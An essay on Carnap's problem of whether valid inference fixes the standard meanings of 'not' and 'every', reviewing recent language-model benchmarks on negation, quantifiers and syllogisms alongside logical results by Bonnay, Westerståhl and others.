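Later results complicate the account. Gautam and colleagues found that when one cup in a pair was shown to be empty, even children aged two and a half chose the other cup in that pair on 72 per cent of trials. When the experimenter instead revealed a sticker under A, so that B had to be empty, children did not reliably move to the other pair until they were five. They seemed to learn that the sticker was under one cup or the other before they learned that it couldn't be under both. Engelmann and colleagues found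 the reverse in chimpanzees. The chimpanzees chose correctly on 48 per cent of trials after seeing an empty cup, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance, and on 85 per cent after seeing a full one, compared with 67 per cent by chance.

Jones and Call tested 19 great apes themselves. When the apes also made the first choice, one orangutan changed pairs on 89.5 per cent of trials after finding food, but on only 7.7 per cent after finding none. The orangutan could have been reasoning, or it could have been following a simple rule: switch after finding food and stay after finding none. Jones and Call added trials with both pieces of food in one pair, where the rule fails. The orangutan made some of the errors the rule would produce, and the apes as a group no longer solved the original trials either. Jones and Call found no evidence of flexible reasoning, though they say the mixture of trials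 may have overloaded the animals.

Guessing does not account for every success. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* considers an infant who guesses where each of two hidden objects is, and guesses again if the evidence conflicts. The first guess is right half the time and the second corrects half of the remaining cases, so the infant is right 75 per cent of the time. In earlier experiments, infants did not attribute a preference to someone who chose inconsistently in a quarter of the trials. The infants in the new study did, which suggests they were not guessing.

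It is also unclear how success with cups relates to the word "not". *A Continuity in Logical Development* points out that a toddler who hears "The ball is not in the bucket" may simply avoid the bucket. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, 11 of 13 two-year-olds used a negative sentence to exclude one box and choose the other, but 10 followed a puppet's advice when its assertion was false. Eight children passed only the exclusion task, and none passed only the puppet task. The sample is small, but the results suggest that children can draw the right conclusion from "not" before they can deal with a false sentence.

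### Rules that no finite battery excludes

Adding cups or dots rules out one rival explanation at a time. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that another always remains. His best-known example, summarized in PhilPapers' *kripkenstein on meaning*, is a function called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past sums fit both functions.

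The argument also applies to "not". We can define "quot" as a word that reverses the truth value of any sentence up to the length of the longest one tested so far, and leaves the truth value of longer sentences unchanged. Every verdict so far then fits both "not" and "quot". Testing a longer sentence can rule out this version of "quot", but a version with a higher limit will still fit.

Unlike Carnap's valuations, "quot" conflicts with valid arguments, because a true sentence over the limit would have a true negation. The complete consequence relation would therefore exclude "quot". But another example shows that even perfect inference and a good set of test pictures don't together fix the meaning of "not".

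Suppose the pictures show whether Ana and Ben signed, but not whether Dora did. Take two standard valuations that match the pictures but differ on whether Dora signed. Combine them as before, so that a sentence is true only when both make it true. The result is consistent with the consequence relation, and every sentence about Ana and Ben alone keeps its standard truth value, because the two valuations agree on it. Yet "Dora signed" and "Dora did not sign" are both false. The tester can add a picture about Dora, but the same construction works for anyone the pictures still leave out.

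Kripke argued that how a speaker would respond to untested sentences doesn't settle what the speaker means either, because these dispositions are also finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. If a model goes wrong with "not" in a very long sentence, it may have misapplied "not" or correctly applied "quot", and its answers alone don't settle which.

Kripke's sceptic draws the stronger conclusion that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mental life or social life determines what the speaker means (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*). Kripke's own "sceptical solution" concedes that there are no such facts but tries to preserve ordinary talk of meaning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*). The argument applies to people as much as to language models, so it gives no special reason to doubt a model.

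An evaluator can treat "quot" like any contrived scientific hypothesis that fits the data so far. If a model passes on new pictures, longer sentences and unfamiliar subjects, "not" explains its answers better. The valuation that leaves Dora out is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit. A speaker would fit it by using the truth tables wherever the facts are settled and treating every unsettled question as having no true answer yet.

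## How do current models handle "not" and "every"?

Current language models make mistakes with "not" and "every", whereas Carnap's problem arises even for speakers who reason without mistakes. A model may ignore "not", give the same answer to every question, or accept a bad argument because its conclusion happens to be true. Ordinary tests can detect these failures, but whether a failure shows that the model lacks the word's standard meaning depends heavily on how the tester asked the question.

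Language models have had trouble with negation for years. A 2020 study by Kassner and Schütze, cited in *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), found that language models failed to tell negated statements from plain ones. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that larger models were even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Results from tests in 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

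### Repeating the original answer

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a test made of 105,048 pairs of questions. Each pair has a plain question and a version negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They drew the questions from six existing benchmarks: two on facts about the world, two that require reasoning about invented people, and two on pictures. The last column of the table below shows how often a changed answer was still the right kind of thing, such as another city.

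| Model | Plain questions answered correctly (%) | Same answer repeated under negation (%) | Changed answers of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
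| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

The models failed by repeating their answers and seldom produced nonsense. Among the three sizes of Gemma 3, the larger models repeated themselves less often, which reverses the pattern from 2023. Size was not the only factor, since Gemma 3 27B also repeated itself less often than GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. The rates behind these averages varied widely across the six sources. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 26 per cent of cases on one set of picture questions and in 65 per cent on one set about invented people.

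The repetition rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly in their plain form. Without this restriction, a wrong answer to the negated question might come from not knowing the fact rather than from misreading "not". Kim, Koo and Lim also try to rule out this confusion in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*.

The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although the strength of this link varied between models. One might expect the opposite, because someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain knows which city not to name.

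The models also had favourite answers to negated questions of a given type. A model whose favourite city is Paris can correctly answer "Paris" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but that answer is wrong when the question is about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues compared, the model repeated its original answer more often when that answer was also its favourite. Their method may explain part of this difference, because they identified each favourite by counting answers in the same test results, including the repeated ones.

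### Is it a fair question?

Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost any answer would be right. A reader who understands "not" might still suspect it is a slip and reply "Madrid" to be helpful, misjudging what the questioner wanted. "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would be less ambiguous. Yoon and colleagues built a variant that told the model to give an incorrect option, but they removed it and kept only the four negative expressions.

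We can't tell how often a person would also reply "Madrid", because the researchers didn't ask people to answer the questions. They had GPT-5.6 Luna screen the negated questions for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation covered the whole question, and they discarded 17 per cent of the original 126,756 pairs. But they told the model not to reject a question merely for being unusual in conversation. Three of the researchers also checked samples of the questions and of the judged answers.

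An older study, *What BERT is not* (2019), shows why a human baseline matters. It tested an early model on openings such as "A robin is not a", which have so many acceptable endings that accuracy is not a useful measure. The items came from a 1983 experiment on the N400, an electrical brain response that is weaker when a word fits what came before. People showed this weaker response to "bird" even after "A robin is not a", although anyone who knows what a robin is knows that the completed sentence is false. So a person's quick expectations can fail to reflect "not" even when they understand the word.

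A language model's immediate answer may resemble that expectation more than a considered judgement. Yoon and colleagues do not state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before they answered, so their results may reflect either immediate answers or considered judgements. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the models' answers, including its own. The researchers compared its verdicts on repetition with those of human checkers only for answers from Gemma 3 12B, where it matched the majority 98 per cent of the time.

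### How a model gets from "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They compared the activations at the end of the plain question with those at the end of the negated one. Negation shifted the activations in a similar direction whatever the question was about. When they subtracted the average shift, the model went back to its original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases.

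In later layers, attention heads that retrieve the original answer from words such as "Spain" become less active, while other heads raise the scores of cities in general. Some MLP neurons also raise the scores of particular cities, which tend to be the same even when the original answer differs. On this account, the model lowers the score of "Madrid" and raises that of one of these cities, which gives a correct answer as long as that city is not the original answer. It doesn't use the fact that Madrid is the capital to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with theories that people first represent the positive statement and then use it to decide what to reject.

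The same changes occurred when the model repeated itself, but they were weaker. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 per cent in successful cases, but only from 38 to 17 per cent in failed ones. The researchers then doubled the changes in 256 neurons in cases where the model always repeated its answer. The repetition rate fell from 100 to 59 per cent, so weak suppression causes some of the failures.

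Their explanation also requires confident answers to have stronger support, which the suppression must then overcome. The evidence for this is weaker. They measured how much the retrieval heads supported the original answer, and did not find more support in failed cases than in successful ones in any of the four models.

The researchers used the diagnosis to train Gemma 3 12B. Negation already shifts the model's token scores. Their method amplifies this shift until another token outscores the original answer by a margin that grows with the model's confidence, then trains the model to match the amplified scores. They trained it on one set of factual questions. On new questions from that set, negation then changed the model's answer in 96.6 per cent of cases, up from 58.1 per cent. On the other five sets, the rate rose from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent. The model's scores on general benchmarks hardly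 changed.

The comparison methods show how a model can score well without learning to exclude the right thing. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample alternatives raised the rate on the first set to 96.8 per cent, but the model had learned a stock reply to each type of question, which it gave about 92 per cent of the time. When the stock reply was also the original answer, the model changed its answer in only 18.8 per cent of cases, compared with 34.2 per cent before training. Training the model to prefer an alternative to the original answer raised the rate to 100 per cent, but most of the new answers were no longer the right kind of thing.

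### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models with 14,320 yes/no questions about valid and invalid inferences involving "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that this person might be there. The correct answer is yes. If the prompt instead asks whether it is false, the correct answer is no.

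Hasan and colleagues worded some of the negations in two ways, with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that …?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that …?") and with "not" ("Is it not correct that …?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that …?"). They counted the same answers as correct in both. Average accuracy was 52.3 per cent with the prefix and 33.6 per cent with "not", and some of the strongest models showed the largest gaps.

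| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" (%) | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" (%) | The same "not" answers, scored as replies to a request for agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2 | 29.8 | 70.2 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, subtracts the accuracy with "not" from 100, assuming that these models always answered yes or no, as they did in the main test. This gives their accuracy if the questions are read as they would be in conversation. Read literally, "Is it not correct that Ana signed?" asks whether "Ana signed" is not correct, but in conversation it usually invites the listener to agree that Ana signed. On the conversational reading, every answer that Hasan and colleagues marked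 wrong becomes right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemma 4 12B and GPT-5.4 mini do slightly better with "not" than with the prefix. Their low scores may therefore come from following ordinary English usage. Gemma 4 31B does much worse with "not" on either reading, so it may have switched between the two.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and treat the prefix version as the unambiguous control. The same explanation fits their results for "Does it not follow that …?", where accuracy across all models fell to 29.2 per cent. For six of the strongest models, combined accuracy on "Does it follow" and "Does it not follow" was between 50 and 53 per cent, about what a model would score if it answered the first question correctly and gave the same answer to the second. Yet accuracy on "Is it not probable that …?", which can also invite agreement, was 56.5 per cent, so the ambiguity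 doesn't affect every question with "not" equally.

Many models also preferred yes or no regardless of the question, even when it wasn't negated. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes almost every time and still got 54.8 per cent of the test right, because yes was often correct. To detect this bias, Hasan and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for questions where yes is correct and questions where no is correct, and report the lower figure. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50 per cent. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 per cent, led by Gemma 4 31B with 67.5. With the negated questions left out, ten did.

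These figures are for quick answers, because Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the model allowed it and scored only the first answer token. They did not include a human baseline, though they name one as a natural next step.

### "He should" and "he should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), Elkins and Chun tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a shop that would be easy to rob. The model gets a proposal, either that he should rob the shop or that he should not, and must answer "agree" or "disagree".

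Elkins and Chun count agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. By this measure, four small open models endorsed the act 24 per cent of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77 per cent when it used "should not". An earlier version of the paper was titled *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, and the figures seem to suggest that telling these models not to do something makes them favour it.

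The raw answers suggest that the models tended to disagree whatever the wording. They disagreed with "should not" 77 per cent of the time and agreed with it 23 per cent of the time. They agreed with the positive proposals at almost the same rate, so they chose "disagree" about three times in four in both cases. This is still a failure to respond to "not", but it doesn't mean that the models approved of robbery.

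The answers were harder to interpret because Elkins and Chun did not tell the models what they were agreeing or disagreeing with, and the answer form required a choice before any reasoning. A model could choose "disagree" to mean that it opposed the robbery. When people read 102 responses that had been scored as endorsements, they disagreed with the scoring on 39, and in 25 of these the model's reasoning opposed the act. After correction by human coding, the estimated endorsement rate across all models was 34 per cent for "should" and 26 per cent for "should not". Elkins and Chun now treat the uncorrected figures as upper limits.

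Elkins and Chun's scoring also conflicts with one of their conclusions. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small open models endorsed firing 100 per cent of the time, with and without "not". Elkins and Chun interpret this as ignoring the negation. But under their scoring, the result means that the models agreed that he should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is consistent. A model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both statements.

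Reasoning reduced instability in some cases. Elkins and Chun measure instability by the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of endorsement across four wordings. For Grok 4.1, the gap was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Reasoning did not always help in their companion audit of 23 models, in which they told each model to think before deciding. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 had a smaller gap than the ordinary version on the war dilemmas (0.15 against 0.58) but a larger one on the legal dilemmas (0.40 against 0.05).

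None of the proposals were instructions to the model. Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether a model will do something it has been told not to do.

### "Every", and conclusions that are hard to believe

Models do much better on formal logic, as the best scores on *LogicSkills* and *QMFOL* show. But these results don't cover every use of "every". *QMFOL* uses only one-place predicates, so it can't include "Every guest greeted a waiter", where one quantity word falls within the scope of another. If each guest greeted a different waiter, that sentence would be true, but "There is a waiter whom every guest greeted" would be false. A model could get a perfect score on *QMFOL* and still confuse the two sentences.

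The restriction to one-place predicates also matters for Carnap's problem. The rule for swapping two neighbouring occurrences of "every" excludes the reading "all but finitely many things" only when the sentences contain relations such as "is greater than", which one-place predicates can't express.

Syllogisms, two-premise arguments with words such as "all", "some" and "no", test whether a model can set aside its beliefs about the conclusion. The invented examples below show the four combinations of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion.

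| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. All robins are birds. So all robins have feathers. | All birds can fly. All penguins are birds. So all penguins can fly. |
| Invalid | All birds have feathers. All robins have feathers. So all robins are birds. | All robins are birds. All penguins are birds. So all robins are penguins. |

The valid argument about penguins and the invalid one about robins are the difficult cases, because the valid one has an implausible conclusion and the invalid one has a plausible conclusion. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people tend to judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the same tendency in most of the models it tested. *How Language Models Conflate Logical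 Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models given several conclusions to choose from favoured the plausible ones, whether or not they followed. It also reports that later experiments found similar effects with rules of propositional logic.

A recent competition penalized this tendency. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the organizers used 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations, and divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + c), where c is the content effect. The content effect is zero if believability has no influence on the model's answers. An accuracy of 95 gives a score of 95 when c is 0, but only 34 when c is 5. This makes it hard for a model to win if its errors follow believability, even when it answers most items correctly.

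A model that rejects the argument about penguins may still have interpreted "all" correctly. It may have rejected the argument because the first premise is false, or because it checked whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows. Repeating the argument with nonsense words can help to show whether "all" was the problem. If the model accepts "All raths can fly. All toves are raths. So all toves can fly", it can draw this inference with "all", and its training on facts about penguins probably led it to reject the original argument.

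### What a failure proves

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. People who know what "not" means still overlook it when they are tired or in a hurry. A wrong answer therefore shows a lack of competence only if the tester can rule out other causes.

Researchers can check whether a failure has a cause other than not understanding the word by removing a possible obstacle without teaching the model anything about the word. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana improved accuracy on one type of negation item by up to 25 per cent by changing only the prompt, for example by adding a warning. A short warning is unlikely to teach a model what "not" means, so the model probably had some of the ability already. The drop in instability when Grok 4.1 reasons supports the same conclusion.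 *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also reports that models responded consistently to negation even when their accuracy was low. Improvement after training is weaker evidence, because training can add an ability the model lacked.

But an evaluator who attributed every error to performance could never conclude that a model lacks competence. Errors are stronger evidence of missing competence when they persist in ordinary questions, with time to reason and the relevant facts supplied, and also when they follow a rule. *Thunder-NUBench*, by Lee and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for the negation of whole sentences. According to Elkins and Chun's summary, models have to distinguish true negations from similar-looking sentences and often fail. If a model consistently took "The soup is cold" to be the negation of "The soup is hot", it would seem to have learned the wrong rule, since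 both sentences are false when the soup is lukewarm.

The distinction doesn't matter for some decisions. A hospital that wants a model to read notes such as "not allergic to penicillin" needs to know how often the model overlooks "not" in them. A high error rate is a reason not to use the model, even if it would do better with a warning or more time. A low score on "What is not the capital of Spain?" is much less useful to the hospital, because its notes contain no such questions.

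### Where Carnap's problem begins

A speaker with a non-standard interpretation in Carnap's sense accepts every valid argument and no invalid ones. A model that accepts the invalid argument about robins doesn't meet that condition. A model that nearly always answers yes doesn't meet it either, although it may seem to match the valuation that makes every sentence true.

The small models that disagreed with both "he should rob the shop" and "he should not" come closer to Carnap's second kind of valuation, in which a sentence and its negation are both false. But someone who uses "not" in the standard way can also reject both, if they think the act is permitted but not required. A tester would have to use the true negation of the first sentence, "It is not the case that he should rob the shop", and then check whether the model accepts that one of the two must be true and makes no mistakes in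 other inferences. In the audit, human coders found only one response in 198 that treated the act as permitted but not required, so a habit of choosing "disagree" is a more likely explanation.

Carnap's problem arises once a model passes the tests. If a model gets 98 per cent of inference items right and its remaining errors look like lapses, raising the score to 100 per cent would not rule out any non-standard interpretation of "not" or "every".

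## What further structure would fix the standard meanings?

Logicians have mostly tried to close the gap by strengthening the rules of inference, with several conclusions, denials or infinitely many premises. Bonnay and Westerståhl keep ordinary inference and restrict the candidate interpretations instead. They follow a suggestion by Church, who thought that anyone who needs assumptions about meaning should make them openly. They make three, which they expect to hold for any language:

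- Non-triviality: at least one sentence is false.
- Compositionality: the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined fix the meaning of the whole.
- Permutation invariance: logical constants treat all objects alike. Only "every" and "some" need this assumption.

### "Not" and "or"

Non-triviality removes only the valuation that makes every sentence true. Compositionality removes the other non-standard valuations. If the only sentence meanings are "true" and "false", compositionality requires the truth value of "A or B" to depend only on the truth values of A and B. So "or" must have some truth table, though not necessarily the familiar one.

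Suppose an assignment of truth values never makes the premises of a valid argument true and its conclusion false. This fixes every row of the truth table for "or" except the one where A and B are both false. Compositionality, which here means that the truth value of a sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts, fixes that row too. If "A or B" were true when both parts are false, "A or A" would also be true, because A and B have the same truth value. But A follows from "A or A", so A would be both true and false. "A or B" must therefore be false in that row, which is the standard value. Once "or" is standard, the other connectives are too, provided at least one sentence is false.

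With two simple sentences, sixteen valuations are consistent with the consequence relation. Requiring compositionality leaves five of them, the four standard valuations and the one that makes every sentence true. Requiring non-triviality rules out that fifth one.

According to Bonnay and Westerståhl, Carnap's 1943 book already contains essentially this proof. Carnap called the property extensionality and noted which interpretations had it, but he did not use it to solve his problem.

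One argument for compositionality is that it is currently the best explanation of how people learn what sentences mean. A language has infinitely many sentences, so nobody can learn their meanings one at a time.

### "Every"

Correct inference with "every" narrows the readings of "everything" to those of the form "every A", where A is a set of objects that may be smaller than the domain. A permutation rearranges the objects in the domain, for example by swapping two of them. A reading of "everything" is a set of subsets of the domain, and it is permutation invariant if every permutation maps that set of subsets to itself.

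Suppose A contains Ana but not the photographer. If "everything" is read as "every A", it stands for the set of all subsets that include A, and A itself is one of these. Swapping Ana and the photographer turns A into a set that lacks Ana and so does not include A. This reading is therefore not invariant. The same argument works for any A that leaves something out. Rearranging the whole domain gives the whole domain again, so only the standard reading is invariant.

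Invariance alone does not fix the standard meaning of "every", because "some", "most" and "at least two" also treat all objects alike. In a room of five people, an invariant reading of "everyone" can depend only on how many people a set contains, from none to five, so 64 of the roughly 4.3 billion candidate readings are invariant. If nobody in the room has a name, 31 candidates are consistent with the consequence relation, and only the standard reading is also invariant.

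### Sentences that stand for sets of worlds

Truth values leave out most of a sentence's meaning, since all true sentences have the same truth value. Semanticists therefore often let a sentence stand for the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. "Not" then turns one set of worlds into another, and on the standard interpretation the new set contains all the worlds outside the original.

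Compositionality alone now excludes much less. Two worlds form four sets, so there are 256 ways to assign a set to each set, and with three worlds there are more than sixteen million. Bonnay and Westerståhl nevertheless prove that the classical consequence relation fixes "not", "and", "or" and "if", provided that each connective stands for one operation on sets of worlds. For "not", a shorter argument than theirs is enough:

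1. The valid arguments for "and" make "p and q" true in exactly the worlds where p and q are both true.
2. No world makes both p and "not p" true. Every sentence follows from the two together, including a sentence that is true in no world.
3. The negation of a sentence that is true nowhere is true everywhere. By step 2, "p and not p" is true nowhere, and its negation is a tautology.
4. Suppose some world w makes neither p nor "not p" true. Let q be true in w only. Then "p and q" is true nowhere, so by step 3 "not (p and q)" is true everywhere. But "not p" follows from "not (p and q)" and q, which are both true in w. So "not p" is true in w after all.

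Non-triviality is unnecessary here because a simple sentence may stand for any set of worlds, including the empty one. Step 4 relies on the same freedom to obtain the sentence q. Without this freedom, "not" can have a non-standard meaning even if the consequence relation is classical. Bonnay and Westerståhl cite Lloyd Humberstone's possibility semantics as an example, which replaces complete worlds with partial possibilities and restricts the sets that sentences can stand for.

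This result fixes what "not" does to a sentence's content, but not when a sentence with a given content counts as true. Suppose a sentence's content is a set of worlds, and there are two worlds, one where only Ana signed and one where only Ben did. The host with the smudged guest book thinks one of these worlds is actual, and that a sentence is true if its set contains that world. The speaker who thinks nothing settles who signed can use the same sets and the same operation for "not", but counts a sentence as true only if its set contains both worlds. "Ana signed" and "Ana did not sign" are then both untrue, as on the combined valuation. Compositionality excludes that valuation when it applies to truth values, but not when it applies only to contents.

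### Where the principles succeed and fail

Tong and Westerståhl (2022), in *Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic*, prove that the consequence relation of intuitionistic logic and compositionality together fix the standard meanings of the connectives. Intuitionistic logic doesn't accept "A or not A" as a general law. In its usual semantics, a sentence stands for a set of stages of knowledge, and whatever holds at one stage holds at all later ones. "Not A" holds at a stage if A holds neither then nor later. Their proof covers several rival semantics, and the classical result about possible worlds follows from it as a special case.

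They also show that the choice of test questions matters. Wesley Holliday gave them an example of a non-standard interpretation under which all logical truths hold but some valid arguments fail. A simple version for classical logic uses possible worlds. Each connective treats a sentence that is true in at least one world as if it were true in all of them, then applies the standard operation. Compound sentences therefore behave as in two-valued logic, and every tautology is true in every world. But when p is true in every world and q in only some, "if p then q" is true in every world even though q is not. A benchmark that tested only whether sentences are logically true would not detect this interpretation, while one that tested whether q follows from p and "if p then q" could.

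Compositionality does not always fix the standard meanings when there are more than two truth values. In the Logic of Paradox, a sentence can be true, false or both, and "both" counts as true in assessing arguments. "Both" ranks between false and true, "A and B" takes the lower of its parts' values, and "A or B" takes the higher. A different table for "not" fits the same valid arguments as the standard one.

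| A | not A, standard | not A, rival |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| both | both | false |
| false | true | true |

If "both" counts as true, the rival table and the tables for "and" and "or" match the classical ones. The rival therefore respects every classically valid argument, including every argument valid in the Logic of Paradox. It is also compositional and makes some sentences false, so neither principle excludes it.

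Permutation invariance helps to fix "every" and "some", but it doesn't fix "there are uncountably many". "There are infinitely many" is determined, because it entails "there is at least one", "there are at least two" and so on, and follows from all of them together. Infinite sets come in different sizes, and "there are uncountably many" means that a collection is larger than the set of natural numbers. The logic of this phrase has a complete list of axioms, but they also hold if the phrase is read as requiring certain larger infinite sizes. All these readings depend only on how many objects there are, so invariance doesn't rule any of them out.

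### Are the assumptions allowed?

Murzi and Topey object that the principles are assumptions about meaning, while inferentialists claim that use determines meaning without such assumptions. Bonnay and Westerståhl do assume that the learner already knows, or guesses, which words are connectives, which are quantifiers, and what kind of thing each stands for. A tester doesn't need to defend inferentialism and can use any available evidence. But inference scores don't provide evidence for the principles, so the tester has to find it elsewhere.

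Del Valle-Inclán doubts that the principles are well supported even for people. Calling the all-true valuation far-fetched does not explain how speakers know that it is wrong. He also thinks that the argument from learning doesn't establish compositionality in the strict form the proof needs. For example, a speaker could learn the combined valuation by working out a sentence's truth value in both standard columns and calling the sentence true if it is true in both. That finite rule covers infinitely many sentences, yet the resulting truth values are not compositional.

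*Carnap's Problem, Definability and Compositionality* (2024) argues that Bonnay and Westerståhl's solution fails but that a modified version works. One of its objections uses the example in which each predicate applies either to everything or to nothing and "every" means "some". The example shows that the solution depends on assuming that a predicate may apply to any subset of the domain. Murzi and Topey again deny that the example is deviant. They think Bonnay and Westerståhl's mistake is to give each candidate interpretation a meaning for "every" in addition to the truth values it produces. Either way, a tester who shows only pictures in which all or none of the dots are red cannot tell "every" from "some".

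His other objection is that "every" breaks the rule of compositionality. Suppose everyone signed but only Ana was a guest, and let x stand for Ana. Then "x signed" and "x was a guest" are both true, but "for every x, x signed" is true and "for every x, x was a guest" is false. The truth value of the whole therefore does not depend only on the truth value of the part. In *Determinate Compositionality*, Trueman calls it embarrassing that first-order logic, which is obviously compositional, fails the standard definition.

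The usual remedy gives "x signed" a richer meaning, the set of all assignments of objects to variables that make it true. But richer meanings allow more operations on them, and del Valle-Inclán shows that the three principles then no longer fix even "not". One of his constructions uses sets of assignments that no formula can express. For example, no formula can express the set of assignments that give infinitely many variables the same object, because a formula contains only finitely many variables. A deviant "not" can leave this set unchanged, when it should give the set of all other assignments. It can still treat all objects alike and work normally on every set that a formula does express. Murzi and Topey's reply seems to apply here too, since replacing the standard "not" with this one never changes the truth value of a sentence.

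Del Valle-Inclán's own solution sets a stricter standard for when an interpretation respects an argument. People accept the step from "7 and 8 are counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture" to "7 is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture" without knowing which numbers, if any, are counterexamples. He concludes that an interpretation of the logical words must make valid arguments preserve truth no matter how the other words are reinterpreted.

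This excludes "every A" directly. Let "F" apply to exactly the members of A, and let "Dan" name someone outside A. If "every" means "every A", then "Everyone is F" is true and "Dan is F" is false, although the second follows from the first. The argument no longer needs non-triviality or permutation invariance. Del Valle-Inclán acknowledges that it still assumes that connectives stand for truth functions and quantifiers for sets of subsets.

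### Properties to look for in a model

A tester could turn these principles into checks on a language model. The checks below apply the theorems and do not come from a published test. Non-triviality is the easiest to check, because the tester needs to find only one sentence that the model judges false given the facts. The other checks require both behavioural tests and an examination of the model's computation.

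A further requirement is that a logical word apply the same operation to every clause. The behavioural part of this requirement is a substitution test. The tester shows the model a picture, collects clauses that it judges true and clauses that it judges false, and puts "It is not the case that" in front of each. Every verdict should reverse, whatever the clause's length or subject. Suppose the model judges both "The dot is red" and "The dot is red and the square is red" false. If it judges the negation of the longer clause true but the negation of the shorter one false, no single truth table describes its "not". The combined valuation has this pattern. For "or", the tester replaces one half of the sentence with another clause of the same truth value and checks that the verdict on the whole sentence stays the same.

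Behavioural tests cover only the clauses that the tester tries. A researcher could also look inside the model for activations that represent a clause's truth value before "not" is applied, and use activation patching to replace them with activations from a different clause. The model's verdict on the negated sentence should stay the same if the two clauses have the same truth value, and reverse if they have opposite values. If patches from clauses with the same truth value had different effects, that would count against the model using a single operation for "not". Separate components for different kinds of clause would not count against it if they produced the same results, because compositionality concerns which function the model computes, not how it computes it.

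**Only the clause's truth value should affect the verdict on its negation.** Suppose a picture shows a yellow lemon and a blue banana. "The lemon is yellow" and "The banana is blue" are both true, but only the second is surprising. If a model judges both correctly but goes wrong only on the negation of the second, its handling of "not" depends on something besides truth. A tester can vary plausibility, length and familiarity in this way, but may overlook the feature that matters. An intervention can test this more generally by keeping the activations that carry the clause's truth value and replacing those that carry anything else about it. If the verdict then changes on the negated sentence but not on the plain one, that is evidence that the model's "not" depends on more than truth. If both verdicts change, the intervention probably disturbed the truth value as well.

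The requirement is too strict for a model that has to use a sentence's content later, for example to answer a question about which animal is not in the picture. Then "not" may depend on the whole content, but it should still give the same result for two clauses with the same content, such as "Ana signed the book" and "The book was signed by Ana". The theorem about possible worlds is the relevant one in this case, and it does not determine when the model counts a sentence as true.

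The activations might also represent the model's confidence in a clause instead of its truth value. Suppose Ana is as likely to have signed as not. A good reasoner gives "Ana signed" and "Ana did not sign" a probability of one half each, and "Ana signed or Ana did not sign" a probability of one. But "Ana signed or Ana signed" has a probability of only one half, although its parts also have a probability of one half each. Confidence in an "or" sentence therefore can't depend only on confidence in its parts. If the substitution test for "or" fails, the activations may represent confidence, in which case the failure would not count against the model's "or" having its standard meaning.

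**Two negations cancel out.** "It is not the case that it is not the case that the dot is red" should get the same verdict as "The dot is red". There are only four operations on a single truth value: keep it, reverse it, always give true or always give false. Only keeping and reversing restore the original value when applied twice. One case in which a single "not" changes the verdict rules out keeping, so these two observations identify the standard operation if "not" works on truth values. They are weaker evidence if "not" works on contents. With two worlds, ten operations on contents restore the original when applied twice, and only one of them is the standard "not".

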